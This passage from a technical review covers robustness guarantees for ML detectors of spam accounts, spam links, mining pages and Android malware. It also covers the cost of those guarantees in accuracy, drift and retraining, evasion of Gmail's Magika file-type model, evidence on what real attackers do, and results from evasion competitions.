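The rule for spam accounts covers a change to any one low-cost feature, but not to several together. With δ = 0.98, an account flagged with at least 98% confidence must still be flagged after such a change. The rule doesn't protect less certain predictions, so the detector can still use low-cost features to decide borderline cases.

Redundancy extends this protection to changes in several features. The researchers put the eight low-cost features into four groups, covering the profile, the number of tweets, links and mentions. For any two groups J₁ and J₂, and for x and x′ that differ only within them, the rule is

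$$g(F(x)) \ge \delta \;\text{ and }\; \big(x_{J_1} = x'_{J_1} \text{ or } x_{J_2} = x'_{J_2}\big) \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') \ge 0$$

A spammer who changes only the two link features therefore can't disguise an account flagged with 98% confidence. To evade detection, the spammer would have to change features in at least two groups.

Small neighbourhood covers slight changes to all the features at once. The researchers measure each change in standard deviations (σ_i for feature i) and require that

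$$\max_i \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\sigma_i} \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |F(x) - F(x')| \le c\,\varepsilon$$

For spam accounts, ε is 0.1 and c is 50, so moving every feature by up to a tenth of a standard deviation changes the score by at most 5.

These constants determine how much protection a guarantee gives. With the usual logistic function for g, an account detected with 98% confidence has a score of 3.9. Under a stability limit of 8, it could still evade detection by changing one feature, because its score could fall to −4.1. For spam links, the small-neighbourhood rule allows the score to change by 15, so by itself it protects only links whose predicted probability of being malicious is within a millionth of 1.

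The limit for mining pages is much tighter. Each of the seven features can change the score by at most 0.1, so a page that scores 0.35 can't evade detection unless at least four features change. Changing all seven moves the score by at most 0.7. Since benign pages score below 0, no page can score 0.7 or more, so the detector's confidence never exceeds about 67%. It also satisfies the high-confidence rule trivially, because no page reaches 98%.

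### Boost, verify, repair

Chen, Liao and colleagues train a detector to obey these rules by alternating between improving its accuracy and repairing violations. After XGBoost adds a tree, a solver looks for a pair of inputs that breaks a rule. If it finds one, a training step removes the violation. When the solver proves that no violation remains, XGBoost adds the next tree.

The solver uses an integer program similar to the one that finds the smallest change that evades a detector. That program starts from a known input, whereas here both x and x′ are unknown, so the new program needs two copies of every variable. If it has no solution, no pair of inputs anywhere in the feature space breaks the rule.

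The researchers illustrate the procedure with a detector for mining pages that uses two features, WebAssembly and the number of web workers. They write each leaf of a tree as a logic rule. For example, one rule adds −1.99 to the score if a page has no WebAssembly and at most one worker. The detector is supposed to be monotone in the number of workers, because a page with more workers is more suspicious.

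The solver finds two pages with WebAssembly, one with a single worker and one with three, and the page with three workers scores lower. Call the scores of the two pages R₁ and R₂. The repair step adds the constraint

$$R_1 \le R_2$$

This constraint applies to every page that satisfies the same rules as one of these two, so it corrects many violations at once.

The method then retrains the detector under the constraint. Gradient descent can't adjust thresholds with sudden jumps, so the method temporarily replaces each jump with a steep curve. After each update, it moves the scores to the nearest values that satisfy all the constraints so far. If R₁ were 1.0 and R₂ were 0.6, it would set both to 0.8. After retraining, it restores the sharp thresholds and runs the solver again. In the example, one repair is enough.

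Retraining can change the thresholds as well as the scores, so the repaired rules may no longer form a tree. The procedure can also fail if no scores satisfy all the constraints, though the researchers found a detector for every combination of rules they report.

### What the guarantees cost

The table gives true and false positive rates for detectors trained to satisfy one rule at a time, and for those trained to satisfy all the rules set for the dataset.

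| Rule | Spam accounts | Spam links | Mining pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (XGBoost) | 87.0% / 2.3% | 99.0% / 1.5% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Monotonicity | 83.2% / 3.2% | 96.3% / 3.5% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Stability | 86.0% / 2.1% | 92.9% / 3.3% | 100% / 0.3% |
| High confidence | 86.1% / 2.6% | 97.6% / 5.4% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Redundancy | 85.5% / 3.2% | Not used | Not used |
| Small neighbourhood | 83.9% / 2.5% | 97.1% / 2.8% | 100% / 0.3% |
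| All combined | 81.6% / 2.4% | Not reported | 100% / 3.2% |

For spam accounts, all five rules together reduced the true positive rate from 87.0% to 81.6%, so the detector missed about two-fifths more malicious accounts. The false positive rate hardly changed. For mining pages, the combined rules increased the number of wrongly flagged pages from about two in 600 to 19 in 600. For spam links, the high-confidence rule alone more than tripled the false positive rate.

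Some of the loss comes from the training method rather than the rules. XGBoost's own monotone option caught 86.7% of spam accounts with 2.7% false positives, and 99.4% of spam links with 1.7% false positives. Both results are better than the repair method's for the same rule. The combined detector for spam accounts also had fewer false positives than the one trained for monotonicity alone. Chen, Liao and colleagues attribute its better overall ranking of accounts to training the early trees only on features that satisfied some of the rules automatically. A better training method might therefore reduce the loss from the other rules too.

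Keeping low-cost features and limiting their use with a rule can be better than dropping them. The detector with the high-confidence rule caught 97.6% of spam links, while a tree ensemble of the same size that used only the high-cost features caught 79.9%.

Stricter limits generally reduced accuracy. Lowering the stability constant for spam accounts from 8 to 2 cut the true positive rate from 86.0% to 83.3% and raised the false positive rate from 2.1% to 2.9%. That loss seems modest, given that with a constant of 2, an account flagged with 98% confidence cannot evade detection by changing just one low-cost feature.

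The median training time was 25 minutes for mining pages, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, compared with about one minute for ordinary XGBoost. Finding violations took most of this time, even though the detectors had at most ten trees. The EMBER2024 detector has 500 trees, so the method would need a much faster solver to work at that scale.

The researchers also trained neural networks to follow the same rules, using adversarial examples instead of proofs. A later attack found violations in every one of these networks that was trained to detect spam links.

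### From feature values to real files

When a detector fails a check in the feature space, that doesn't always mean a real attack exists. In the PDF study, an unrestricted gradient attack found evasive feature values for more than 99% of the malicious files, on average across the neural networks. When the researchers built real PDFs from 495 of these, only about 6% evaded detection and were still malicious. The exact solver found evasions of the monotone trees for every test file by changing at most 15 features, but every PDF built from them had lost its exploit.

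A successful proof is more reliable, but it covers only the changes it assumes, and editing a real file can have side effects beyond those. Hidost records the shortest path to each object in a PDF, so deleting one subtree could give a shared object a new path through another. If the verifier allows changes only in the first subtree, its proof doesn't cover the resulting file. The proof also assumes that the detector can read the file. In the PDF study, the parser failed on 32 of the 3,448 malicious test files, so the researchers could not verify the detector's robustness on those files.

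Global guarantees depend on features in the same way, and also on a judgement about which ones are easy to change. The high-confidence rule for spam links covers changes to the four tweet features only, because Chen, Liao and colleagues classed all 21 redirect features as hard to change. If some redirect features are easier to change than the researchers assumed, as the earlier ratings for cost-aware trees suggest, a spammer could use them to evade the detector even though it satisfies the rule.

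A global guarantee also does not mean that a detector catches malware, since a detector that labels every input benign satisfies all five rules. The high-confidence and redundancy rules apply only to inputs flagged with at least 98% confidence, and Chen, Liao and colleagues do not report how many of the malicious accounts or links reach that level.

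## Robust detectors in daily use

Researchers often test a detector on similar numbers of malicious and benign inputs from the same period. Live traffic is mostly benign and keeps changing, and the detector is usually one of several checks an attacker has to get past.

### False alarms on a million links

Suppose a platform checks a million links a day, of which 1% are malicious. The ordinary spam-link detector from the work on cost-aware trees, with a false positive rate of 0.89%, would wrongly flag about 8,800 of the 990,000 benign links. The cost-aware model M2, with a rate of 4.09%, would wrongly flag about 40,500. If each false alarm took a minute to check, the platform would need about 18 people working eight-hour days to check those from the ordinary detector and about 84 to check those from M2.

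The share of alarms that are correct depends on π, the share of inputs that are malicious:

$$\text{correct alarms} = \frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}}$$

Here TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In the test data, 44% of the tweets were malicious, and about 95% of M2's alarms were correct. If only 1% of tweets were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, only 19% of M2's alarms would be correct, compared with 53% for the ordinary detector.

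Detectors are easier to compare at the same false positive rate. At a rate of 1%, each would produce 9,900 false alarms a day on this traffic. The ordinary detector would then miss about 30 of the 10,000 malicious links, the cost-aware model M1 about 390, and M2 about 2,050.

Several studies, including Joyce and colleagues' on EMBER2024 and Incer and colleagues' on monotone detectors, report detection at a false positive rate of about 1%. Fewer studies compare robustness at a fixed false positive rate. Zaro's study of network intrusion did so by setting every threshold to flag about 1% of benign traffic before measuring evasion. The MalSets comparison used F1 scores, which don't show how many false alarms an operator would face.

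Low false positive rates are also hard to measure. AV-Comparatives' *Mobile Security Review 2025* checked Android security products for false alarms on 500 clean apps. A product that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of about 0.6%, which would mean nearly 6,000 false alarms on 990,000 benign inputs.

### Drift and retraining

Drift is the gradual divergence of live data from the data a detector trained on. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) traced most of the decline of one linear Android detector to roughly 100 features. One feature recorded the use of DES, an old cipher that malware authors used to hide parts of their apps. As malware used DES less, the feature became a weaker sign of malware.

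Chen, Liao and colleagues point out that drift weakens local guarantees because the test files no longer resemble live data. Suppose a verifier can prove robustness for 95% of the test files. A new malware family then grows to a fifth of all malware, and the verifier can prove robustness for only 30% of its files. The share of files with a proof falls to 82%, although the detector hasn't changed.

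Drift doesn't affect a global guarantee, although the detection rate can still fall, as it did for Incer's monotone detector.

Operators usually respond to drift by retraining, which can undo earlier protection. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested this over three years of Android apps in time order, with seven detectors that included a random forest but no boosted trees. The attack adds pieces of benign code to malicious apps and uses reinforcement learning to choose the pieces and decide when to submit the app to the detector.

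The table gives averages for the seven detectors. Monthly retraining used 400 newly labelled apps that the detector was uncertain about. The performance score summarises F1 over the three years, and higher is better.

| Detector | Performance score | Evaded, white-box attacker | Evaded, attacker sees labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Retrained monthly | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
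| Adversarially trained, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarially trained, then retrained monthly | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Retrained monthly with evasive examples | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary retraining kept the adversarially trained detectors more accurate, but they missed about a fifth of the attacks. Including evasive examples in the monthly retraining prevented nearly all of this loss of robustness.

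The lowest evasion rates are probably too optimistic, because the attackers in this test did not adapt to the updated detectors. In a separate test, white-box attackers that learned against the adversarially trained detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time on average, and only 1.9% of the time against the random forest, the best result of any detector. When McFadden and colleagues instead trained the same kind of forest on evasions from the earlier attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, the new attack succeeded against it 77.4% of the time.

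Attackers can also acquire new ways to change an app. McFadden and colleagues adversarially trained detectors using only half of the available pieces of benign code. An attacker with the same half evaded the detectors 8.7% of the time, but one with the full set evaded them 91.3% of the time. Retraining on evasive examples therefore works only as long as the defender updates it to cover the changes attackers can make.

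Fast updates can also increase false alarms. In *Challenging antivirus against elusive Android malware over time*, Dell'Orco, Valeriani and colleagues (2025) hid malicious code in ordinary apps and tested antivirus products at five intervals. The products quickly adapted to the hiding techniques, but some began to flag the original app even when it contained no malicious code.

### The file-type model in Gmail

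Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger systems. An attacker may therefore not need to evade the malware detector.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found a weakness in how Gmail chooses a malware scanner for each attachment. To save computation, Gmail first checks an attachment for known malware, then identifies its file type and sends it to a scanner for that type. A neural network called Magika helps identify the type. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF, the PDF scanner never examines the file, so making that scanner more robust wouldn't help.

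Changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats, and the files stayed valid. With Google's permission, the researchers then sent a modified malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account. The demonstration was limited because they chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners had missed, and they had to get past Gmail's other file-type checks in ways that might make a victim less likely to open the file.

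Gmail used the same Magika model that Google had released publicly, so an attacker could practise on an exact copy. Magika's developers had acknowledged that they hadn't designed it to resist attack. Google did report that it allowed specialised document scanners to examine 11% more files.

Nasr and colleagues tried adversarial training but rejected it as a fix. Training Magika to withstand changes of up to 10 bytes reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training it to withstand changes of up to 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training covered still succeeded almost every time.

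Google instead deployed a private version that scrambles the input with a secret key before classifying it, so practising attacks on the public model reveals little about the private one. With this defence, even a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. An attacker who obtained the private model and its key could still evade it, and one who could submit a very large number of test files might also succeed.

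### What real attackers do

Most evidence suggests that real attackers use simpler methods than researchers do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved deliberately computed evasions, whether with gradients or otherwise. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand.

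The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a few of the others and found tricks known for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) later used 100 of the company's evasive pages, and its examples include a blurred logo and an odd background pattern. It cautions that only the attackers could confirm whether they meant these features to fool a detector.

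The sample may also miss the most successful attacks, because a page that the detector confidently labelled benign would not have been among the uncertain pages.

Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, avoided this problem by studying messages that had passed every security layer at five companies and that employees then reported. The messages, collected over ten months, came mostly from small campaigns, about which automated systems had little data. Most of the web domains they led to had existed long before the messages arrived. But the study can't include messages that employees also failed to recognise.

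Layered systems make it harder to work out how to evade a model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences, in which the early layers block attacks that rely on many attempts. Every layer combines learned models with other techniques, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the end. The response depends on several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message affected the outcome.

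### Evasion competitions

Two teams that relied only on their knowledge of phishing also did well in the 2021 MLSEC anti-phishing contest, where teams had to evade a detector with as few queries as possible. One won with 320 queries and the other came third with 608. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the number of queries alone may be a poor measure of how much work an attack takes.

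In 2025, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organised the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition for defenders. Detectors were trained on apps from 2017 to 2019 and tested on apps from 2020 to 2022. To qualify for the two evasion tracks, a detector could wrongly flag at most 1% of 5,000 benign apps.

DeepTrust (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) won the track on feature-space attacks. It uses two neural networks with different adversarial training, and flags an app if the first network's score is at least 0.78 or the second's is at least 0.5. If neither is, it usually rechecks the first network's score against a lower threshold of 0.5. An attacker therefore has to fool both networks, and can't simply lower their average score.

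The table shows how much malware each detector caught when the attacker could change up to 25 or 100 features. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues added XGBoost and the random forest for comparison. These two were not competition entries and had no protection against evasion.

| Detector | False positive rate | Caught, no attack | Caught, 25 changes | Caught, 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% |
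| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% |
| DREBIN | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0% |
| XGBoost | 0.12% | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0.40% | 54.4% | 5.3% | 2.5% |

DeepTrust was clearly the most robust, but it still missed four-fifths of the malware under the strongest attack. It wrongly flagged 49 benign apps, just under the limit of 50, while XGBoost flagged only six. The comparison would have been fairer at a fixed false-positive rate, because XGBoost could have used a lower threshold and caught more malware, though probably not enough to close the gap under attack.

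In the track on real modified apps, the attacker did not know the detector or its features. The best official entry, a neural network called C-PCT, caught 35.8% of the modified malware. DeepTrust was not an official entry in this track but caught 77.7%, almost as much as it caught without an attack.

The third track measured drift, with no limit on false positives. DREBIN came first with a score of 0.793, and DeepTrust scored 0.782. The method from *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, which limits the weights of unstable features, scored only 0.760.

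### Preparing for rare attacks

Some researchers conclude that the benefits of robust models seldom justify their drawbacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world attacks, mostly from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. It argues that some would not have achieved a real attacker's goals and that academics carried out others without malice. It recommends managing the risk through other parts of the system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that attackers can't see the gradients of a deployed intrusion detector and usually can't query it, and that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

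The lack of known incidents is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a successful evasion raises no alarm. Attackers don't need gradients from the deployed model. McFadden and colleagues trained their attack on substitute detectors. Using only the labels from the real detector, it then evaded detection 78.8% of the time within 20 queries. In the Gmail study, the attackers could calculate gradients because the deployed model was public.

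But simple attacks are reason enough to protect many detectors. In tests by Herzog and colleagues, even randomly chosen benign code disguised most of the malware that LightGBM had caught.

The more malicious links a robust detector misses when there is no attack, the more common evasion must be to justify using it. At a 1% false positive rate, M1 catches 3.6% fewer malicious links than the ordinary detector. Even if M1 stopped every evasion, it would catch more overall only if spammers could disguise more than 3.6% of the links that the ordinary detector would otherwise catch. For M2, the threshold is about 20%. An operator could estimate the current evasion rate from user reports and manual checks of unflagged links, but the rate might rise once spammers found that evasion worked.
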